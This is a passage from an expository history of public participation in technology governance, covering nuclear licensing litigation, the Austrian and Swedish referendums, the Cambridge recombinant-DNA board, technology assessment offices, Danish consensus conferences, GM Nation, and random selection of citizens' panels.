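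People who objected to a nuclear power station, by contrast, usually had no federal budget line to vote down, because electricity companies owned the plants. The Atomic Energy Commission both licensed and promoted the reactors. Objectors could appear at its licensing hearings, but Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) explains that the commission had until recently assessed only a plant's radiation, and not other effects such as the hot water it would pour into a river.

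The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, gave them grounds to sue. The commission took eleven months to write full rules for applying it. The rules required the staff to prepare an environmental statement for each reactor, but the hearing board could ignore the statement unless someone at the hearing raised the issue. The board also had to accept other agencies' certificates that a plant met their standards, such as those for water quality. Together with national conservation organisations, a Maryland citizens' group worried about a plant on Chesapeake Bay challenged the rules in court.

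In July 1971 they won. The D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) held that courts could make agencies follow the Act's procedures. The commission could not "sit back, like an umpire", the D.C. Circuit wrote, and wait for opponents to raise environmental questions. It had to consider them itself at every important stage. Its reliance on other agencies' certificates was, in the words of the D.C. Circuit, a "total abdication of responsibility". After the ruling, a licence required roughly these steps:

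1. The company submitted a report on the plant's environmental effects with its application.
2. The commission's staff drafted a detailed statement. It covered the expected effects, the harm that nobody could avoid, the alternatives, and any resources that the project would use up for good.
3. Other federal agencies, state and local governments and members of the public could comment on the draft.
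4. The final statement and the comments went to the hearing board, which had to consider them even if nobody opposed the plant.
5. The commission weighed the economic and technical benefits of that particular plant against its environmental costs, and considered alternatives that would change the balance.
6. Opponents could then ask a court to check whether the commission had done all this properly.

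The commission had to carry out this review before allowing construction and again before allowing the plant to operate. It could not put off the question until plants already under construction were finished, when a change would have cost the most. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) observed that the decision also put every other federal agency on notice.

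For the first time, an ordinary citizens' group could force the commission to produce evidence and explain its choice, which comes close to a duty to respond. But the commission could follow every step and still license a harmful plant, because judges could overturn the balance it struck only if that balance was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. In 1978, in a case about the Vermont Yankee reactor, the Supreme Court limited judges further. It told lower courts to stop adding their own procedures and said that the decision whether to develop nuclear energy at all belonged to Congress and the states. The Maryland plant received an operating licence in 1974.

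### Did the opponents slow nuclear power down?

Within a decade American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors, and people still disagree about how much the objectors had to do with it.

The case for blaming hearings and lawsuits starts with how reactors are financed. Most of the cost comes before the plant sells any electricity, so a company that has borrowed a billion dollars pays interest for every month of delay. Opponents could therefore make a plant more expensive by delaying it, even if they lost. Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* states that the commission stopped licensing reactors for eighteen months after the ruling while it rewrote its rules. The objectors were also becoming better informed. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, another chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, local groups had struggled to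 find a respectable technical basis for their fear of a serious accident. Then the Union of Concerned Scientists, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, joined the case against the state's Pilgrim reactor. Its doubts about emergency cooling helped bring about long national hearings and stricter rules.

However, a pause in licensing did not necessarily mean a pause in building. In April 1972 the court that had decided Calvert Cliffs rejected as premature a request to halt work on one plant during its new environmental review, as recorded in Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972). The market also changed after the oil shock of 1973. Growth in American electricity use fell from about 7% a year to roughly 3%, and interest rates rose. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade, along with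 many coal plants, which had faced no comparable licensing process.

The Bailly plant in Indiana shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Its owner applied in August 1970 for a permit to build on the shore of Lake Michigan, and the commission's staff and a fifteen-member safety committee reviewed the application (*515 F.2d 513*). The appeals court set the permit aside in 1975 because the site was too close to a town, but the Supreme Court ruled against the objectors within months. The company then had trouble with the foundations, and in 1981 it gave up the project, as the objectors had wanted. By then its cost estimate had risen about tenfold and construction had barely begun.

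Falling demand seems to explain the mass cancellations better than lawsuits do, because it also affected plants that nobody had sued over. Lawsuits probably mattered most when demand was falling, since a utility that urgently needs the electricity will wait out a two-year delay that would persuade another to cancel. Rising reactor costs were not a wholly separate cause, because they came partly from safety rules that objectors had fought for. Whether that added cost was waste or overdue caution depends on what one thinks of the rules.

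### Austria votes on a finished plant

Austria's government asked its voters directly whether they wanted nuclear power, but only after the country's first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was complete and had all its permits. Neither Congress nor the courts ever asked Americans that question directly.

Both main parties had supported the plant. The conservative People's Party withdrew its support in 1977, after years of protest marches, letters to newspapers and local meetings. The governing Social Democrats still wanted to open it, but their youth organisation proposed a referendum, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky agreed in June 1978. Parliament passed a law permitting the peaceful use of nuclear power, including the start-up of Zwentendorf, and the ballot asked whether that law should take effect. *Austria's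 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group PLAGE, describes the money already spent as the strongest argument for a yes vote.

On 5 November 1978, Austrians rejected the law that would have allowed the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to open, by 1,606,308 votes (50.47%) to 1,576,839 (49.53%), according to Zwentendorf's *The year 1978*. Turnout was 64%. The vote was binding, so the plant stayed shut. In December, parliament went further and banned nuclear power generation in Austria.

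The question was narrow enough that everyone knew what had to happen next, but it was less clear what the voters had meant. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave some conservatives who had no objection to reactors a reason to vote no. He stayed, and won the next election comfortably. According to the House of Austrian History, his government and its successor kept looking for ways to open the plant until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended those efforts. The owners had already agreed in 1985 to liquidate the company, by which time Zwentendorf had cost 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion. Austria's later near-unanimity against nuclear power probably owes more to Chernobyl and the political parties than to a referendum decided by 29,469 votes.

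Collingridge expected control to become costly and slow once a technology was built. Austria's rejection of the completed Zwentendorf nuclear plant in 1978 was costly, but a single day's vote decided it.

### Sweden's three options

Sweden had six reactors running and six more finished or under construction when it held its own referendum on 23 March 1980. The Social Democrats had resisted a vote until the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the year before. The parties could not agree on two options, so the ballot offered three, called "lines".

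| Option | Main supporters | What it proposed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | Use no more than twelve reactors, then phase them out as jobs and welfare allowed | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, plus energy saving and public ownership of large power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | No new reactors, and close the six running ones within ten years | 38.7% |

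Another 3.3% of voters cast blank ballots. Line 2 came first by less than half a percentage point. Every option ended in a phase-out, so people who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently had no option to vote for. Lines 1 and 2 together won 58% for finishing and using all twelve reactors. Lines 2 and 3 together won 78% from voters who wanted more than the conservatives' minimal plan, though they wanted quite different things.

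The referendum was only advisory, and parliament had to work out what the public had decided. Later in 1980 it resolved to close the last reactor by 2010, a date that had not appeared on any ballot. Meanwhile Sweden put the other six reactors into operation, doubling its fleet within five years of a vote in which every option was to end nuclear power. It closed the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005 and dropped the 2010 deadline. In 2010 parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones, and from 2024 it removed the limit on their number. The governments in office at each stage could claim, with some justification, that they were not defying the voters.

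Austria's voters had real power over one decision because they voted yes or no on a single existing plant. The Swedish ballot combined questions about the size of the programme, its timetable and who should own the power stations, and the parties that wrote the options kept most of the choice for themselves.

### Asilomar: the scientists set their own rules

Biologists working on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, began to worry about its dangers before any accident happened. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They did, and in February 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

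*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg himself settled the list of about 150 molecular biologists to invite. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, which argued that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The participants did not formally discuss the letter. That evening a panel of lawyers told them that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say. By Fredrickson's account, this mostly made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves.

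The conference agreed that most work should restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Berg called the last vote on the statement after the lunch bell had rung, over the protests of a colleague who had not seen the final wording. Four or five people opposed it. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

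Few professions have restrained themselves so early. Asilomar is a partial answer to Collingridge, since the scientists acted while changing course was still easy. But the people who set limits on the research had careers that depended on it. The rules also applied only to laboratories with federal grants, so a company without one could ignore them.

### The Cambridge review board

A year later Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research at P3, the second strictest of four physical containment levels. It announced a public meeting in a classified newspaper ad that didn't mention recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, and a local weekly put the story on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, called hearings.

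Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) argues that Cambridge's important step was to treat the research as a matter of local public health. Massachusetts cities had long had the power to prohibit nuisances and causes of sickness, regardless of who funded the work. In July 1976, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

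A City of Cambridge letter of August 1976 describes how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He appointed eight residents alongside the city's health commissioner. He had rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute and hardly any were neutral. He had also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time lobbying the rest. The residents included a nurse and social worker, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor specialising in infectious disease, a neighbourhood activist and a former councillor. They also included Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who later chaired the board, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University and sympathised with Science for the People. The panel was varied, but Sullivan chose its members himself rather than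 by lot.

The board could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and committee reports. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions, mainly that P3 laboratories use weakened bacteria that would rarely survive outside the laboratory. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that two Harvard biologists, George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the board's work. This is some evidence that lay people can master a technical dispute if they have enough time and can question both sides.

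The board's advice was not binding, but the council turned nearly all of it into law. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the 9–0 vote for the ordinance on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, including those by private companies as well as universities. It banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and required laboratories to monitor their workers' health. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member with no ties to the institution. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

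David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of Asilomar's organisers, complained that the ordinance forbade experiments the federal rules allowed. The board had less influence over the purpose of the research, and described the philosophical issues of genetic engineering as outside its remit. It also had no say over work in the next town. One councillor, Barbara Ackermann, predicted that scientists who could not use their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont".

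The first serious test with a private company came in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology firm based in Switzerland, wanted to open a laboratory near MIT. The Biohazards Committee was nearly dormant by then, and the city discovered that it had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. Biogen helped to revive the ordinance. Scheffler found that the company preferred Cambridge partly because the debate there was settled, while neighbouring cities might still refuse. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full permit review every year, which could have shut an expensive plant at any time. The council agreed to an annual inspection instead and passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one.

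The company helped write its own rules, which resembles Selznick's informal co-optation, and the city had started to want the tax revenue. Vellucci cast the only vote against, but by 1982 he was privately telling another firm's chief executive both "I'm going to roast you" and that he wanted that firm in Cambridge. Still, the first company had to negotiate in public over sewers and waste with a city that could refuse it permission, a power that no federal law gave anyone.

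Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, conclude that the strict ordinance helped anchor the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. The city's closeness to Harvard and MIT must explain much of that. Firms in California also prospered while avoiding towns that might regulate them. At the least, the rules didn't drive the industry away from Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had local rules.

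The ordinance also depended on someone continuing to enforce it. Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, wrote in *The Cambridge Model* in 2003 that Boston had an almost identical law but had let its standing committee lapse. When Boston University proposed a biodefence laboratory, the university was able to restrict access to the details and largely set the terms of the public debate.

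## Technology assessment offices and citizen panels, 1972 to 2010

Cambridge appointed its review board during a dispute, when Harvard already had plans for its laboratory. Supporters of technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions, hoped to start earlier. The US Congress set up a national office for such assessments in 1972, and Denmark later included ordinary citizens in the work.

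### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s members of Congress got much of their technical advice from the people asking them for money. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. Nixon's officials later tried to keep critical reviews of the supersonic airliner confidential while Congress was paying for it. In the 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

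Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Executive agencies had to supply any information the office asked for. The office's governing board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and could issue subpoenas by majority vote. The board appointed a director, who sat on it without a vote. Congress gave the office $2 million in its first year and $21.3 million in 1995. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143, so contractors did much of the work. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments and shorter papers.

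An assessment usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. Staff checked whether they had the resources and whether interest was broad and bipartisan, then the board decided whether to go ahead. According to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*, the staff put together an advisory panel of experts and interested parties for each major study. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts, but nobody tried to make its members agree. After a further outside review, the director approved the report and the board authorised its release. The committee received the full report, which was also available to the public, and every member of Congress received a summary. The process took one to two years. Reports set out options without recommending one, so that members of either party could use them.

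Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own support staff. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the office's budget, said the office had "good, solid professionals" but duplicated what other congressional agencies could do. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the General Accounting Office, for example, employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Other critics said the technology assessment office's reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Some Republicans had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when it criticised President Reagan's planned missile shield. Senator Jesse Helms called that work "both pernicious and distorted". Years later, Representative Rush Holt argued that the shield clearly would not work as claimed and that the office had said so.

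A proposal to keep a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service, at $15 million a year instead of $22 million, failed. Money alone doesn't explain the closure very well, because *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Sclove, 2010) reports that the office documented one study that helped the government save more than $500 million. The complaint about slowness seems stronger, since even a perfect report is of little use to the committee that requested it if it arrives after the vote.

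### Did the office involve the public?

The office regarded its advisory panels as public participation, and nearly 5,000 outsiders a year came to these panels and its workshops. Sclove argues that the office still never learned to gather the informed views of lay people. He campaigns on the subject and in 1997 initiated the first American version of a Danish citizens' panel.

He starts from the value judgements that any assessment involves, such as which effects to study. The office often presented its reports as neutral. It assumed that a panel of experts who disagreed would cover the range of reasonable opinion. But experts who disagree about missiles may still have similar incomes and education, and the same interest in future research funding. If so, their disagreements cover a narrower range than the public's.

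A former staff member called the charge that the office had lacked citizen participation "outrageous". The dispute is partly about who counts as the public. In the terms of Fung's democracy cube, the panels included experts and paid representatives of organised interests, and people who belonged to no organisation had little chance of a seat. It is hard to know whether such people would have changed any of the reports, because the office never tried including them.

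Congress defunded the office but did not repeal the law that created it. The Government Accountability Office, formerly the General Accounting Office, later took up technology assessment and produced 16 studies between 2002 and 2019, fewer than the old office produced in a typical year. In October 2026, five House members introduced a bill for a new Congressional Office of Technology. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) justifies it almost entirely by the need for independent expertise, with AI as one of its main examples. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. That would address the old complaint about speed but leave hardly any time to consult the public. The bill specifies no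 funding, and similar bills in earlier Congresses did not advance.

### A Danish consensus conference, step by step

Denmark created its Board of Technology in 1986. The board adapted an American format from 1977, the consensus development conference, in which experts assessed medical technologies, as Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, explains. In the Danish version, a consensus conference, lay people question the experts in public and write the report themselves. Sclove describes the usual procedure:

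1. **Topic.** The board picked a subject that parliament would soon discuss. It had to be broader than the toxicity of a single chemical but narrower than a whole national environmental strategy. A steering committee, perhaps with an academic, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and a campaigner, oversaw the project.
2. **Recruitment.** The board advertised in newspapers or wrote to a random sample of 2,000 people. Volunteers sent a one-page letter about themselves and their reasons for applying. From 100 to 200 replies the board chose about 15 people of varied backgrounds who had no special knowledge of the subject or particular interest in it.
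3. **First weekend.** With a neutral facilitator, the panel discussed a background paper and began to write its questions. The board then looked for scientists, ethicists and interest-group representatives who could answer them.
4. **Second weekend.** The panel read more and refined its questions. The board settled the list of experts and asked them to prepare short answers in plain language.
5. **Public hearing.** The conference took place in the parliament building, in front of journalists, politicians and anyone else who came. On the first day each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes. On the second day the panel cross-examined them.
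6. **Report.** The experts left, and the panel wrote 15 to 30 pages by the end of the third day, noting any points on which it could not agree. On the fourth day the experts could correct factual mistakes but nothing else, and the panel then presented its report to the press.

The panel wrote its questions before the board had chosen most of the experts, which gave the citizens unusual control over the agenda. Their control was incomplete because the steering committee approved the background paper they started from. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, adds that citizens picked their experts from a list organisers had drawn up.

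In 1992 a panel considered genetically engineered animals. Its members worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, and that people might then start to see each other the same way. They thought altered animals released into the wild could out-compete wild species, but saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in a fenced field. They also supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity.

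A panel could also examine the experts' own methods. In May 2003 one considered environmental economics, including the use of cost-benefit analysis to decide environmental policy. Blok sat in the audience and studied the documents, but he could not attend the panel's private discussions. He found that the economists had to defend assumptions they normally took for granted, because other experts were there to challenge them. The economists were not very successful with the citizens, largely, he argues, because they failed to reflect on their own values. This gives some support to Sclove's suspicion that expert studies contain value judgements the experts do not notice.

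### What the Danish parliament did with the reports

The panels' reports were not binding, but Sclove credits conferences of the late 1980s with influencing three decisions of the Danish parliament. Parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned the irradiation of food except dry spices. The decision about animals concerned the choice of research to pursue, which lay panels seldom affect. It is unclear whether parliament would have decided differently without the panels, since Danish politicians may have shared the same worries.

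For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) sent members of parliament a questionnaire and interviewed some of them in depth. He concluded that participation should support ordinary politics rather than replace it. According to Sclove, the members Joss interviewed mostly appreciated the conferences, and several reached for reports they kept on their office shelves. However, their appreciation does not show that they acted on the reports.

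The Danish Board of Technology held a conference on genetically modified food in March 1999 with 14 citizens, according to Participedia. The 2018 article *Listened to, but not heard!* compares public concerns about this food with what members of parliament discussed in 2002 and 2015. Many Danes objected that the food was unnatural, but parliament did not consider that objection in either debate. The article does not directly test the 1999 panel's influence, but it gives reason to doubt that a decade of conferences had taught politicians to take up the public's concerns.

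The conferences probably did more for public discussion. The board paid for more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and by 1995 about 35% of Danes knew something about consensus conferences. Companies also took notice, and the Danish biotechnology firm Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research strategy after a panel criticised engineering animals to suit factory farming but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases.

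The Danish Board of Technology was cheap to run, with an annual subsidy of about 13 million kroner, or $1.7 million, and a staff of about twelve, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology*. The government's 2012 budget plans nonetheless included closing it. In an open letter to Danish members of parliament, the German Bundestag's *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology*, the chairwoman of the Bundestag's research committee said she was very surprised by the plan. The Danish parliament, Folketinget, still passed *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, the act that abolished the board's legal basis. The board's staff carried on as a private foundation, which took the name Democracy X in 2024, according to EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies.

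The American office worked only for Congress, and few voters had heard of it. The Danish board was much better known, but it was closed too. Both depended on an annual decision by the politicians they advised.

### A fixed share for ethics in the Human Genome Project

One American programme had reliable funding. In 1990 the United States began the Human Genome Project to map and read all human genes. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. James Watson, who led the project at the NIH, had told a reporter at a press conference that he would set aside part of the budget to study its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The share was 3% at first, and Congress later wrote 5% into law. The ELSI programme is still running. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives the set-aside for fiscal 2023 as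 $23.53 million, more than the Office of Technology Assessment ever received in a year, before adjusting for inflation.

The money paid mostly for research and training, on questions such as what employers and insurers might do with a person's genetic test results. An ELSI researcher who thought the project should slow down could publish an article saying so, but had no power to slow it. Thomas Murray, a member of the programme's working group, said in 1992 that the group was neither a commission nor a regulator and had no authority to speak for the public. He worried that people would misunderstand this and become less vigilant.

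In an official evaluation, the Joint NIH/DOE Committee, which the NIH and the Department of Energy appointed, found that the working group had far too many responsibilities for a single body and that, as a subcommittee of the two agencies' genome advisory councils, it was in the wrong place to shape national policy. The committee recommended dividing the group's work among several committees at suitable levels of government. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) includes a paper on the programme subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?"

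Because the ethics budget was tied to the science budget, ethics research grew with the project, and nobody had to fight for its funding every year. But the scholars who might criticise the project drew their grants from it. They were also specialists in law, ethics or medicine, so the programme did little to involve the general public, and it gave the public no role in decisions about the project. This way of paying for independent study has nevertheless lasted longer than either assessment office.

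### GM Nation and the people who turn up

In 2003, while deciding whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops, the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" and promised to take lay views into account alongside those of its expert advisers, according to *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006). *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the aim of learning what people thought "particularly at the grass roots level". The government promised slightly more than ordinary consultation but kept the whole decision.

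An independent steering board ran the debate. Anyone could attend the large public meetings, join local or online discussions, or fill in a questionnaire (New Statesman, 2003). The result looked decisive, as FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported that an overwhelming percentage of participants were uneasy, suspicious or hostile.

A team from Cardiff University, the University of East Anglia and the Institute of Food Research spent twelve months studying the debate from the inside. In February 2004 they called it an innovative and important experiment. They also concluded that it had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling in Britain, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

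The likely reason is self-selection. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 strongly oppose a new crop, 1,000 strongly favour it and 8,000 don't much mind. A public meeting might attract 10% of the opponents, 2% of the supporters and 0.5% of everyone else. The meeting would then have 100 opponents, 20 supporters and 40 others, so opponents, who are 10% of the town, would make up more than 60% of the meeting. Ten more meetings would not help if the same kinds of people kept coming at the same rates. A very large consultation can therefore be as misleading as a small one, and people may trust it more because of its size.

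The organisers of GM Nation could partly check whether the open meetings reflected wider public opinion, because they also recruited small groups of people who had not volunteered for the debate. Each group met, spent some time looking into the subject, and met again. Participants began less hostile and less certain than the people at the open meetings. As they learned more, many became more worried about the risks, though they also saw more merit in some uses, such as medicine. So the open meetings exaggerated public hostility, but it would be wrong to infer that the rest of the country was in favour and just needed more information.

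Open meetings show how strongly people feel, and a determined minority may know something that the majority doesn't. But percentages from these meetings are not survey results. The Danish panels also relied on volunteers. The board received 100 to 200 replies to 2,000 letters, so at least nine in ten people did not volunteer, and it could balance its panel by age and occupation only among those who replied. Governments that wanted a better cross-section later used larger panels chosen by lot.

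When the evaluators published their findings, the government seemed ready to approve GM crops anyway. In March 2004 it gave conditional approval to one variety of maize, but the manufacturer, Bayer, soon withdrew the maize because of the conditions. The debate may have made ministers more cautious, but it is hard to separate its influence from that of the government's own crop trials.

### A weak duty to involve the public in nanotechnology

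Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In Congress, the House bill for a national nanotechnology research programme provided for citizens' panels to evaluate the work periodically. According to the blog Technopolis (2004), the Senate's version dropped this provision and the final act restored part of it. President George W. Bush signed the act in December 2003.

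The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* requires the national nanotechnology programme to provide for public input and outreach. Officials must hold regular public discussions, "as appropriate", through means such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events. American laws rarely mention consensus conferences. However, an agency could arguably meet the requirement with educational events alone, such as a series of museum evenings, which are on the informing rung of Arnstein's ladder. The clause does not require anyone to respond to a panel's recommendations or to hold a discussion before spending the money.

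The same act also required officials to speed up research and get products to market. Fisher and Mahajan call these "dueling" policies, because attention to public concerns may well mean going slower in some places. The clause on public input, as amended, was still in force at the end of 2022. Universities and non-profit organisations ran most of the experiments with citizen panels. Sclove counted at least 16 American trials of European methods by 2010, none of which had a formal place in a government decision.

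### France's nanotechnology debate

The French prime minister announced a great public debate on nanotechnology in May 2006, according to the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The debate began in October 2009, after a law had committed the government to holding it and seven ministries had asked the National Commission for Public Debate, an independent body, to organise it. France pursued nanotechnology without waiting for the results. Minatec, a large nanotechnology centre in Grenoble, opened in 2006, and the government funded research throughout.

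The commission planned 17 public meetings around the country. Some earlier, smaller French debates had gone fairly peacefully, but this time opponents disrupted meetings or forced the organisers to cancel them. The Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre dismissed the series as a promotional tour for a technology that was advancing regardless, and wrote that it was time to fight the technology rather than debate it. By the group's count, the commission cancelled half of the meetings. The organisers moved the last discussions online. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported that fewer than ten real exchanges took place and that 3,216 people took part, against the 10,000 to 15,000 the organisers had hoped for. Organisations also contributed 51 written position papers.

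In a parliamentary reply, the government called the disruption a denial of democracy and blamed a few fanatics. The disruption did stop other people from speaking, including some who shared the activists' doubts. But the activists had a serious point about timing. Because France had already invested in nanotechnology, it could no longer have an open debate about whether to do so at all, though it could still have had a useful one about labelling or the protection of workers. The official subject was the "general options" for developing and regulating the technology.

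The commission's president, Philippe Deslandes, insisted that the debate had taken place. The protesters were not solely responsible for the low turnout. The organisers delivered their report on 13 April 2010. The ministries then had to say what they would do about nanotechnology, which would have been required even without a debate.

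## Randomly selected citizens and decisions on nuclear power and climate, 2012 to 2020

Choosing people by lot avoids much of the self-selection that distorted GM Nation's open meetings, because the organisers decide whom to approach. Most of the people they approach still refuse, however. Japan, South Korea and France all tried some form of random selection on energy or climate policy between 2012 and 2020, and each government made a different promise about what it would do with the participants' conclusions.

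Members of the French citizens' assembly heard evidence over several months and wrote recommendations together. Japan and South Korea used deliberative polling, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed. It surveys a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. Participants don't have to agree or write a report, so the result is a set of percentages and how they changed.

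### Drawing a panel by lot

Suppose that farmers make up 10% of a country and an organiser picks 15 people at random. Each seat has a 0.9 chance of going to somebody who isn't a farmer, so the chance that no farmer gets a seat is 0.9 multiplied by itself 15 times, or about 21%. With 100 seats, it falls to about 0.003%. Panels of 100 would have ten farmers on average, but about one in seventeen would have five or fewer.

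Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people and draw the panel from those who volunteer, typically 2% to 5% of those invited (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, 2021). Some countries add a step before the invitations. For the German assembly on nutrition, organisers first had to choose which towns would receive letters, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025).

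The volunteers are seldom a good cross-section of the population, and university graduates tend to be over-represented. Organisers therefore set quotas, so that a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women. Quotas guarantee seats to the groups they cover, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If half the population are graduates but 70 of 100 volunteers are, a panel of 20 needs ten graduates and ten non-graduates. Each graduate who volunteers then has a 14% chance of a seat, compared with 33% for each non-graduate.

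Balancing a panel requires giving volunteers somewhat unequal chances of selection, but Flanigan and colleagues found that organisers had been accepting far more inequality than necessary. The older computer programs added members one at a time and avoided anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of joining it, so someone with several over-represented traits might almost never get a seat.

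The replacement program, called LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. To do this it builds a collection of complete panels that all meet the quotas, calculates how likely each panel should be, and draws one. The researchers compared it with an older program on the volunteers for ten real assemblies, including these four:

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older program | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
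|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | At most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | At most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | At most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | At most 14.9% | 20.0% |

People with over-represented traits may volunteer more readily, but this cannot fully make up for the poor odds the older program gave some of them in the draw. In a typical case, the volunteer with the lowest odds had less than a hundredth of the average chance of being selected. To offset that, such a person would have to be more than a hundred times as likely to volunteer as the average person, which is impossible when 2% to 5% of people respond.

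LEXIMIN also made the draw easier to watch. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers numbered 1,000 possible panels from 000 to 999 and picked one with lottery machines. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels they were on.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) warns that volunteers can manipulate LEXIMIN by lying about their traits. Because LEXIMIN raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, a false answer could greatly improve a volunteer's chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead proposes a rule equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, and uses mathematics to speed up the search. No program can correct for a trait that the organisers haven't measured. The few per cent who volunteer may have more free time or stronger opinions than other people of the same age and education.

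### Two unfinished reactors in South Korea

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and halt construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near the city of Ulsan. The reactors were already about 29% complete. In June he said that a deliberative poll would settle the matter. *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) reports that he promised to accept the result unconditionally. No law required him to keep this promise. *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* (World Nuclear News) reports that in July the state-run company building the reactors suspended work for three months, which it expected to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

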